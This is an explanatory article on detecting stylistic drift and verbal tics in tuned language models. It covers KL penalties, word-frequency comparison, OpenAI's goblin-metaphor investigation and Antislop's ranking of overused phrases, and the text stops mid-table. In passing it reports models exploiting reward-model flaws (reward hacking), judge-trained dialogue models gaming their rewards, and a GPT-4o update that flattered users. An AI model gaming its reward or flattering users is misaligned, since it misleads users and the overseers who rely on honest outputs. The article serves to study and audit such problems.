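# Detecting stylistic drift in tuned language models by comparing token frequencies with a reference model

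## Reference models, token frequencies and verbal tics

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a large body of text, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions in a way people like. Tuning can also introduce unintended stylistic habits, which users call verbal tics. For example, a particular word may keep appearing in unrelated answers, or many replies may open with the same compliment. The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models are a well-known case.

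One way to find a tuned model's verbal tics is to compare its output with that of a reference model. The reference may be the same model before tuning, an earlier release, or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) from the same training run. A word's frequency shift is how much more often it occurs in the tuned model's output than in the reference's. A program can measure this shift for every word at once, and also for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens). Model diffing is the broader search for systematic differences between two models, without a preset list of what to look for.

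### From base model to tuned model

Tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

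The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on carefully chosen examples of questions with good answers. Preference training comes next and works on whole responses. People, or other models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained then generates a batch of responses, known as rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace the learned score.

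One plausible way for a tic to get in is that the reward model gives a single score to the whole response. That score doesn't separate a clear explanation from the stock phrase in its second sentence, so if the two tend to occur together in responses that score well, training raises the probability of both. The reward model may also simply overrate the phrase. Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, where training kept raising the score after the answers had stopped getting better. He leaves open which errors in the process produce these signs.

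More recent training runs show similar side effects. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small language model acting as judge needlessly reaffirmed details from the conversation, put several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses, and repeated recent turns word for word. Better filtering prevented some of the simpler exploits, but a reward term based on length introduced new ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that the n-gram repetition score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on rubric rewards. A second training scheme, with a curriculum and pairwise rewards, brought the score down to 7.52, so whether training on rewards increases repetition depends on which outputs the reward favours.

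### The KL penalty and its blind spot

Developers have long known that a model trained on reward alone will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives to a response y, and Q(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y)),

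where the sum runs over all possible responses to a prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows fastest where the tuned model puts weight on responses that were very unlikely under the reference. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls.

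The divergence between the tuned model and the reference can't be calculated exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response and there are too many of them. In practice, researchers estimate it from responses sampled from the model during training, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). The simplest estimate, also given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes each token's log-probability under the tuned model and subtracts its log-probability under the reference. Adding up these differences gives an estimate for the whole response. Shah and colleagues list language drift among the problems that a penalty on this divergence is meant to mitigate, along with over-optimisation of the reward and the forgetting of earlier skills.

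The penalised objective has a known best solution, which Lambert derives:

P(y) ∝ Q(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where r(y) is the reward. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its score. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes this as a tilt of the reference toward high-reward responses, with the penalty as the price of raising the unlikely ones. For a verbal tic the price turns out to be tiny.

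Take a word that occurs in 0.1% of the reference model's responses and 1% of the tuned model's. Responses with the word have become ten times as probable, and the natural logarithm of ten is 2.303. Responses without it have gone from 99.9% of the total to 99%, a log ratio of about −0.00905. Averaged over the tuned model's output, this gives

0.01 × 2.303 + 0.99 × (−0.00905) ≈ 0.014 nats per response.

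That is the minimum. The tuned model pays exactly this much if nothing else about its responses has changed, and any other change comes on top. The same calculation for other shifts shows how long the word stays cheap:

| Share of responses containing the word | Minimum KL, nats per response |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 |
| 0.1% to 100% | 6.9 |

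Suppose training has moved the model 10 nats from its reference in total. The tenfold rise in the word accounts for 0.014 nats, or about 0.14% of that. Sampling error would also hide a change this small. If the log ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 3 nats (an assumed but plausible figure), an average over 1,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.095 nats, nearly seven times the word's contribution. Even a perfect estimate of the total wouldn't identify the word, because raising the share of responses with a bulleted list from 50% to a little over 58% adds the same 0.014 nats.

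The reward needed to make the word more common is also modest. By the formula for the best solution, responses containing it need a bonus of about 2.3 × β to go from 0.1% to 1% of all responses. Shah and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1 in one set of runs on mathematics problems. At 0.05, the bonus is roughly 0.12, on a scale where a correct answer receives a reward of 1.

There is a more general reason why small drifts can raise the reward while adding little KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. It suggests that this is because, close to the starting point, reward changes in proportion to the change in the model, whereas the divergence changes with the square of that change. The first steps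 away from the reference model, such as a slight preference for a word, can therefore raise the reward with almost no increase in divergence.

In practice the penalty is often weaker than the textbook version, or missing. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero, arguing that a tie to the reference limits the exploration needed to find new ways of reasoning. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty did better on a reasoning benchmark than one trained with it for most of the run, then fell back as its gap to the reference widened. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target value. The total divergence then stays near the target whether or not a tic is forming. The paper's main result, which is theoretical, is that KL regularisation does not mitigate errors in the reward if they are heavy-tailed, meaning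 that very large errors are not vanishingly rare.

The KL penalty is still useful because it discourages a model from putting the same word into every answer. If the reference model uses the word in 0.1% of answers, doing so adds nearly 7 nats to the KL. But a model can have many tics that each appear in about 1% of answers while its total KL looks healthy, so somebody still has to look for them word by word.

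### What makes a frequent word a tic

A frequency shift is not necessarily a defect. Developers tune models to change what they write, and a model that has learned to answer medical questions will use "dose" more often. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". It adds that raw frequency is not enough evidence of a tic, because technical terms need repeating, transitions can clarify an argument, and reassurance may suit a personal disclosure. The expression must also recur across comparable contexts, or within one long conversation, and be compared with language that serves a similar purpose for a similar audience.

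Wu and colleagues propose separate measures for how often a pattern occurs and how often it is unwarranted. Response incidence is the share of responses in which the pattern occurs at all. Contextually unwarranted incidence is the share in which it occurs and an annotator judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 responses contain the word "tapestry", and annotators accept it in the 10 about actual weaving but object to it in the other 30. Incidence is then 4% and unwarranted incidence is 3%. A program can calculate the first figure from a word list, but the second requires judgement about context. Wu and colleagues ask that the annotators' instructions include examples of proper use as well as examples of error.

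Response length also affects the share of responses that contain a given word, because longer responses have more room for it, and preference training tends to make responses longer. If the tuned model writes answers twice as long, a rare word will appear in nearly twice as many of them even if its rate per thousand words is unchanged. Whether that counts as a shift depends on the question. It matters to a reader who is tired of the word and now meets it more often per answer, but an engineer looking for a faulty reward would want the rate per thousand words.

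The review's taxonomy also includes patterns that no single word identifies, such as formulaic contrasts, generic reassurance and restated conclusions. Word counts can detect such a pattern only if it uses fixed vocabulary. This limitation is one reason some methods compare descriptions of responses rather than the words themselves.

### Reading samples

The baseline for any automated method is a person reading outputs. Reading requires no word list or access to the model's internals, and the reader can judge a phrase in context as soon as they notice it. It works well for common habits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper about cheating on programming tasks, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues observe that people can often catch very widespread exploits easily, because these are likely to occur even in a small number of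 samples. The same reasoning applies to verbal tics. A tic present in 10% of outputs has an 89% chance of appearing in at least three of 50 samples.

Someone reading a small number of samples can easily miss a rare tic. If a tic occurs in a share p of outputs, and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A reader of 100 samples therefore has only a 39% chance of seeing a tic that occurs in 0.5% of outputs.

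A reader probably needs to see an odd metaphor about three times before suspecting a pattern. A tic in 0.2% of outputs has an 8% chance of appearing three or more times in 500 samples. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,150 samples, which would take more than fifty hours to read at a minute each. The reader would also have to notice the third occurrence even if it came two thousand responses after the first. Even at this rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would produce the tic 20,000 times a day.

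Comparison with a reference makes the task harder. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.5% of responses from both the tuned model and the reference. If a reader samples 100 responses from each, there is about a 24% chance that the phrase will appear at least once in the tuned model's sample and never in the reference's. Significance tests for word counts address this problem, given enough text. Baker and colleagues describe manual monitoring as the only general strategy so far for mitigating reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, and consider it "unlikely to scale" as outputs grow more complex and more widely used. They were considering agents' actions as well as their prose. For rare verbal habits, reading fails to scale even when the outputs are short and simple, because the number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of the habit.

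Readers are more likely to spot a verbal tic if they read high-reward rollouts. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that training gradually makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones disappear, so high-reward rollouts give an early view of how the model's output will change. If the reward model overrates a phrase, the phrase will be more common in these rollouts than in the output as a whole.

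Reading only the top-scoring responses can make a rare tic much easier to find. Assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the tic adds one standard deviation to a response's score. A tic that appears in 0.2% of all rollouts then appears in about 1.8% of the top-scoring 1%. Someone who reads 500 responses drawn from that top 1% has a more than 99% chance of seeing the tic at least three times, compared with 8% for 500 responses drawn at random. If the tic adds only half a standard deviation, the chance is still about 65%. Collecting the 500 top-scoring responses takes 50,000 rollouts, but no one has to read the rest.

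Undeserved rewards are another reason to read there. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas, tested several automatic judges on examples that experts had labelled. A judge that decided in a single call had a precision of 0.85, so about 15% of the ideas it approved should have been rejected. The paper treats such mistakes as worse than failing to reward some valid ideas, because they can push the model toward exploitable shortcuts during training.

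Reading the top-scoring responses makes a tic easier to find only if the tic raises the reward. A phrase that the model learned from supervised fine-tuning examples, and that has no effect on the reward, is no more common in those responses than in others. Good answers also score highly, so the reader has to separate tics from the many features that deserve their reward.

### Which reference, and what to compare

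An automated comparison can cover far more text than any reader, but someone must first choose a reference model. The base model is the natural choice for seeing everything that tuning changed. However, a base model may not answer the question at all, as Lambert's example shows, so the largest shifts will include the ordinary vocabulary of answering, such as polite openings, headings and second-person advice, which can make a tic harder to spot. Using an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run removes most of these shifts and ties those that remain to one stretch of training, but misses anything already present when that stretch began. Comparison with an earlier release comes closest to what users notice, but two releases may differ in their data, rewards and base model all at once. Outsiders also can't assume that a model's name always refers to the same model. Wu and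 colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on 25 September 2026 without changing the name.

The KL penalty often uses a different reference from these, most commonly the model after supervised fine-tuning, according to Lambert. The reference can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, reports periodically replacing the reference with the latest version of the model in training. Each replacement resets the KL divergence to zero. If a word goes from 0.1% to 10% of responses in one step, it adds 0.37 nats to the divergence. If the reference is reset when the word reaches 1%, the two increases add only 0.16 nats in total. After a second reset at 10%, a comparison with the current reference would not find the word, so looking for tics in such a run requires the older checkpoints.

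The other decision is whether to compare sampled text or probabilities. Sampled text is what readers see, and it is available for any model that can be queried, even if its weights are private. Its weakness is again that rare words require large samples. If a word appears in about one response in a thousand, the comparison needs many thousands of responses from each model before a tenfold difference in rare-word frequencies means much.

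Comparing token probabilities can reveal a change in word use without waiting for the word to appear in samples. Both models process the same passage, and at each position the program compares their logits, the scores a model assigns to candidate next tokens before these become probabilities. A rise in a word's probability from 0.1% to 1% at a given position is then visible in one pass. This method requires access to both models' token probabilities and, in its simplest form, a shared vocabulary of tokens. The choice of passage also matters, because if a metaphor becomes likely only after an opening that the tuned model alone tends to write, text from the reference model won't lead up to it.

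## How OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's staff found the cause. They mostly counted words in sampled text, comparing releases with one another and successive points within a training run. They also compared outputs of a single model on the same task, which requires no reference model.

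### A complaint, a hunch and a first count

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

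OpenAI contrasts the habit with ordinary faults, which tend to lower an evaluation score or make a training metric jump. In spring 2025 the company had already withdrawn an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, that was too ready to validate whatever users told it. Wu and colleagues note that the standard evaluations and preference signals did not detect that change.

OpenAI did not find the rise in "goblin" especially alarming at the time, and the percentage alone can't show whether it should have. A 175% increase means 2.75 times as many uses, but OpenAI gives no starting rate. The word could have gone from one response in a million to nearly three in a million, or from one in a hundred to nearly three in a hundred. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it counted uses per response or per thousand words. Longer answers might explain part of a 52% increase in uses per response, but they would have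 to be nearly three times as long to explain a 175% increase. A count taken from live traffic can also rise because users ask about different things, such as a popular new fantasy game. Giving both releases the same prompts would rule that out.

The researcher's request made the statistical problem easier by narrowing the search to particular words. If "goblin" had appeared in one in 10,000 responses before the launch, a comparison of about 90,000 responses from each release would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.75-fold rise in that one word at the usual 5% significance level. A program that tests 50,000 words needs a much stricter threshold, because at the 5% level about 2,500 words would seem to have changed by chance. Dividing the threshold by 50,000 raises the number of responses needed from each release to about 380,000. Detecting a 52% rise would take about 720,000 responses from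 each release when testing one word and about 3 million when testing 50,000.

OpenAI has far more traffic than that, so it probably had the opposite problem. With hundreds of millions of responses, even a tiny change in a word's frequency is statistically significant, and a new release is likely to change the frequencies of thousands of words. Somebody has to decide which of those words to investigate, and the researcher who found two of them odd had already done that.

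### Splitting the traffic by personality

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI's staff noticed it too and began a second analysis, which led them to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

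Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To see what this means for the rates, imagine 10,000 responses with 30 mentions between them. Nerdy would supply 250 of the responses and 20 of the mentions, or 8 mentions per 100 responses. The other 9,750 responses would share 10 mentions, or about 0.1 per 100. The Nerdy rate is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

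(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

This ratio compares mentions per response. If Nerdy answers tended to repeat the word, the ratio would be smaller when counting only how many responses contained it at least once.

People had again noticed the problem first, but they needed a count to find its source. A user of the Nerdy personality would often see goblins mentioned but wouldn't know that other users hardly ever did, and someone reading ChatGPT responses at random would find only one Nerdy response in every 40. OpenAI's staff still had to decide to divide the traffic by personality, and the company doesn't say whether they first tried other divisions, such as language or subject.

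OpenAI argues that if "goblin" had just become fashionable on the internet, it would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but several explanations remain. People who choose the Nerdy personality may ask more questions about games and folklore. The Nerdy prompt's instruction to use playful language may bring out creature metaphors in any model, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. Training may also have rewarded the metaphors. Putting the same questions to GPT-5.4 with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the differences between users, and giving an older model the same prompt would show how much effect the prompt has by itself. OpenAI doesn't report either test on the released models, and examined the training data instead.

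### Comparing rewards within one task

OpenAI's staff suspected that something in their training for personality instructions was amplifying the word "goblin", because it seemed to become more common with each release. To test this, they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently favoured the outputs with creature words.

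OpenAI gives no formula, but a natural version of the comparison calculates, for each task,

uplift = average reward of outputs with the word − average reward of outputs without it,

and then averages this over the tasks in a dataset. The Nerdy reward showed a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs within one task matters because some tasks tend to produce both the word and a high score. Suppose a model attempts two tasks 100 times each, and using the word "goblin" makes no difference to the score in either. One task asks for a fantasy story, and its outputs average 0.8, with 40 mentioning a goblin. The other asks a question about tax, and its outputs average 0.5, with one mentioning a goblin. If an analyst pools all 200 outputs, those with the word average 0.79 and those without it average 0.61, so the reward wrongly appears to favour the word.

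Comparing outputs within a task also comes closer to measuring what drives training, because a word becomes more frequent if it goes with higher scores on the same prompt. This would be hard to see by reading individual rollouts, since one playful answer could score well for many reasons. Most of the discovery at this step came from counting, although people had the initial suspicion and chose the two words to count. Clustering the highest-reward outputs is a way to start without knowing which words to look for.

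The 76.2% figure shows how widespread the preference was across datasets, but not how strong, because small and large uplifts count equally. It is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If a reward signal were unrelated to the words and each dataset were equally likely to fall on either side, it would produce a result at least this high 1.3% of the time. An audit of 20 such signals would have nearly a one in four chance of finding at least one such result. With 42 datasets, the chance for the same audit drops to about 1%. Coincidence still seems unlikely, because the signal that stood out was for the same personality in which the traffic analysis had found most of the goblins.

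It is less clear whether the reward favoured words like "goblin" themselves or the kind of answer that contains them. An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. A direct test would be to replace only the word "goblin" with a plainer one and score the answer again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, though it concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

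The distinction affects the remedy. If the reward model overrates one family of words, developers can correct that error. But a reward for playfulness in general will promote whatever playful phrases the model already tends to use, so it may promote others after developers remove the goblin metaphors.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, its staff tracked how often the words occurred during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in the samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the samples without it.

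A relative rise can look very different in absolute terms. If the share of Nerdy samples with a goblin went from 1% to 4%, the same relative rise elsewhere might be from 0.01% to 0.04%. A simple model with this property is

log(mention rate) = a + b,

where a depends on the prompt and b on how far training has progressed. The Nerdy prompt raises a, while training raises b for every prompt. On this reading, which goes a little beyond what OpenAI claims, the model did not learn a separate habit for the Nerdy setting. Training strengthened a general tendency, and the Nerdy prompt multiplied it.

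If so, the best place to look for a tic is the setting where it is most common. By the same calculation as for the first count, about 400 samples from each of two checkpoints would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 4%, while a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% would take about 40,000 from each.

OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the wider habit came through transfer from Nerdy training. Another reward that applied to every prompt could also have produced a parallel rise. The audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out from the others, but a firmer answer would require a second training run, identical except that it left out the Nerdy reward. Such a run would be expensive for a model of this size, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

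The company also suggests that a feedback loop could spread a tic further. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, which then becomes more common in rollouts. Developers reuse some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model will learn the tic as part of an ordinary answer.

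How fast such a loop grows depends on how strictly developers select the rollouts and how much of the fine-tuning data they make up. Take the earlier example of a tic that adds one standard deviation to the score, and so occurs in 0.2% of all rollouts but about 1.8% of the top-scoring 1%. Suppose that developers keep only that top 1%, that the rest of the fine-tuning data never contains the tic, and that the model reproduces whatever share it finds in the data. Repeating the process gives these results:

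| Selected rollouts as a share of fine-tuning data | Tic at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.17% |

In this example, selection multiplies a rare tic by about nine, so the loop makes the tic more common only if selected rollouts make up more than about 11% of the data. If developers kept the better half of the rollouts instead of the top 1%, selection would multiply the tic by only 1.7, and selected rollouts would have to make up more than about 60% of the data. OpenAI has not given these figures for its models or said how much of the increase it attributes to the loop and how much to the reward itself.

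### Raccoons, pigeons and frogs

A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next release, found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This is some evidence for the loop, which requires the words to have reached the data. It doesn't show how many of the examples were tics, since a large collection of stories and questions about games would contain some goblins anyway.

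OpenAI investigated further and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It doesn't explain how it found these words. Its staff might have searched for a list of animal names, or looked for words that occurred in the same kinds of sentence as "goblin".

The decision about "frog" must have depended on context. The word fits in a biology answer or a children's story, but is much harder to justify as a name for a software fault. A count can't distinguish between these uses. In Wu and colleagues' terms, "frog" may have had a high incidence, but it had a low unwarranted incidence.

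Filtering out the wrong word would remove good training data. If 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained "frog" and 900 of them used it properly, deleting every example with the word would remove 900 good examples to get rid of 100 bad ones. OpenAI did filter out training data containing creature words, but doesn't say which words the filter covered or whether "frog" was one of them.

OpenAI mentions only one word, "frog", that it examined and largely cleared. It doesn't list other words that the checks flagged wrongly, or tics that they missed and somebody found later, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often its method is right. A search for creatures can't find a favourite adjective or a stock closing sentence, and those may have been spreading through the same data. OpenAI was also investigating its own product, and it published neither the outputs nor the scores behind its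 percentages. A company has less reason to write about a search that finds nothing, so one published success is weak evidence of how well the method usually performs.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its former users then saw the word "goblin" as often as other users did, the retirement alone should have cut total mentions of goblins by about two thirds. OpenAI's chart of live traffic shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to the retirement. In training, it also removed the reward signal that favoured the words.

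These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring that personality had removed most of the goblin mentions from GPT-5.4's output, but the tendency also existed outside it. OpenAI had measured the rise in "goblin" as early as November 2025. Auditing the rewards then might have caught the problem sooner, but the increase seemed too small to justify an audit.

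People noticed the goblin metaphors in GPT-5.5 without counting words. OpenAI employees saw the metaphors as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* traces the first sightings outside the company to people who used GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating computer tasks to autonomous agents. One of them reported that the model couldn't stop calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

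As an immediate fix, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the developer prompt, the standing instructions that Codex gives the model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a 28 April post about the instruction by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. He reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

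An instruction like this changes the output but not the trained model, so counting goblins in ordinary Codex sessions would underestimate the effect of training. For users who want the creatures back, OpenAI has provided a short command that deletes the lines mentioning goblins from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest. Researchers can also use it to run a controlled comparison, giving the same model the same tasks with and without those lines and counting the creature words in each set of answers. The count without the lines measures how often the trained model uses creature words, and the difference between the two counts measures how well the instruction suppresses them.

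### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI says that the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems at their root, but doesn't describe them. Its alignment researchers had already published related methods. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) recaps a two-step method for comparing a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. The method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. The first step is to select the features whose activity differs most between the two versions. This comparison doesn't require a list of suspect words, but it does require access to the internal activity of both models.

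*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to examine users' reactions, in order to detect and diagnose misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. This approach might well have caught the overfamiliarity that users complained about in November 2025. A single "little goblin" is harder to catch, because many users would find it charming or say nothing. In November 2026, OpenAI was presenting another tool, LASER, on its alignment blog. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating for safety, rather than to find pet phrases.

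Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) describes the answers of two GPT-6 models released in September as slightly shorter, with less jargon and fewer unusual turns of phrase. Wu and colleagues observe that OpenAI supports its claims about the models' style with selected side-by-side examples and does not report how often tics occur across all tasks.

OpenAI changed the style of the free version of ChatGPT again on 29 October, when it updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* gives "Excellent question!" as an example of an opening that should disappear. But OpenAI's note on the update contains no comparative results for flattery, according to a specialist site cited in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The only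 relevant figure is the average length of answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, which fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or by about 12%. Shorter answers alone would make a rare phrase in the body of an answer appear in roughly 12% fewer answers, but they wouldn't reduce stock openings, since an answer of any length has one opening.

The update also shows why developers should check more than style after a fix. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Its length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. These figures don't show that the change of style caused the decline, but a developer who counted only flattering phrases would have seen only an improvement.

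OpenAI still recommends that developers use instructions to correct some of its models' habits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises a guide to a model released on 17 November 2026. The model may carry abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer on long tasks, and the guide offers a prompt to prevent this. Like the goblin instruction in Codex, the prompt does not remove the habit from the model itself.

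Outside counts suggest that the best-known habits have become rarer in OpenAI's models while others remain. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an analysis by the search-marketing firm Graphite, finds that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. It uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. But statements about what things are not appear 12 times as often in its writing as in human writing, and a check limited to the tics people already complain about would have missed this.

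## Counting overused words and phrases against human text

OpenAI's staff counted "goblin" because a colleague had already noticed it. A program can find overused words without such a hint by counting every word a model writes and ranking the words by how much more often they occur there than in some other text. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) do this for fiction, using human writing for comparison instead of a reference model's output. They call the results "slop", meaning repeated words and phrases that readers recognise as machine-written. Their software also suppresses the patterns it finds.

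### How Antislop ranks words and phrases

For their main analysis, Paech and colleagues generate 2,000 stories per model from Reddit writing prompts. For every word, and every run of two or three words, they then calculate

ratio = frequency in the model's stories / frequency in human text.

The human frequencies of single words come from wordfreq, a software library of general word frequencies. Those of n-grams come from Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg. Before forming n-grams, the program drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "a", so "voice barely above a whisper" appears in the results as "voice barely whisper".

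Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, uses the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appears in the human baseline, and the word "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often. Its most overused trigrams (runs of three words) include "heart hammered ribs", at 1,192 times the human rate, and "felt profound sense", at 550 times.

Ratios this large depend heavily on how rare the word is in human text. If Gemma wrote "Elara" 500 times per million words, the human rate would be about six per billion. If the human text happened to contain the name half as often, the ratio would double to 171,000 with no change in the model.

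Paech and colleagues define a model's slop fingerprint as its 120 most over-represented words, top 40 bigrams and top 40 trigrams. A word or phrase qualifies only if it occurs in answers to at least three different prompts. They compared the fingerprints of 67 models and found "flickered" among the top 120 words for all but one. "Flicker" and "flickering" were each on more than 90% of the lists. The most widely shared trigram, "voice barely whisper", was in the top 40 for 68.7% of the models.

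This overlap is a good reason to use human text as a baseline. A developer who compared a new release with an earlier one would find no change in the frequency of "flickered" if both releases overused it equally.

However, some of the shared words may be on the lists because the program compares fiction with general word frequencies. "Muttered", "grinned", "nodded" and "whispered" are each in the top 120 for more than two thirds of the models, but they are ordinary words in fiction, and many human novelists would probably overuse them by the same measure. "Containment" and "addendum", which are on about three quarters of the lists, sound like words from a mock-scientific report, a popular form of online horror story. Several prompts may have asked for such reports, in which case the three-prompt rule would not remove these words. A simple check would be to rank the words in human stories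 written for the same prompts and discard any that appear on both lists.

### From ratios to z-scores

Ranking by the ratio favours words that are very rare in the baseline. It also fails for n-grams that never occur there, because their ratio is infinite. The Antislop software gives these n-grams a separate quota, which is 200 of the 500 trigrams in a run that bans 2,000 patterns. The quota keeps them from filling the list, but it doesn't show which of them are there by chance.

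*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference in their share of each party's speech put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top. Ranking by the odds ratio instead favored rare words, whether or not they were informative. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, but the uninformative "April" ranked higher, at 7.4 times.

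Their solution is to divide the difference between two texts by its sampling error. If a word occurs a times among the N words of one text and b times among the M words of the other, the difference in log-odds is

δ = log((a + α) / (N + A − a − α)) − log((b + α) / (M + A − b − α)).

Here α is a number of imaginary occurrences that the analyst adds to the word's count in both texts, and A is the total of these additions over the whole vocabulary. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. It keeps δ finite when a count is zero, and it makes the two texts look more alike, so a word needs more evidence to stand out. The z-score is then approximately

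z = δ / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)).

A z of 2 means that the difference is twice its standard error. As an example, take a million words from each of two models and three words with these invented counts:

| Word | Tuned model | Reference model | Ratio | z, adding 0.5 to each count | z, with general frequencies as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goblin" | 40 | 10 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| "that" | 10,500 | 10,000 | 1.05 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
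| "zephyr" | 4 | 0 | infinite | 1.5 | 1.5 |

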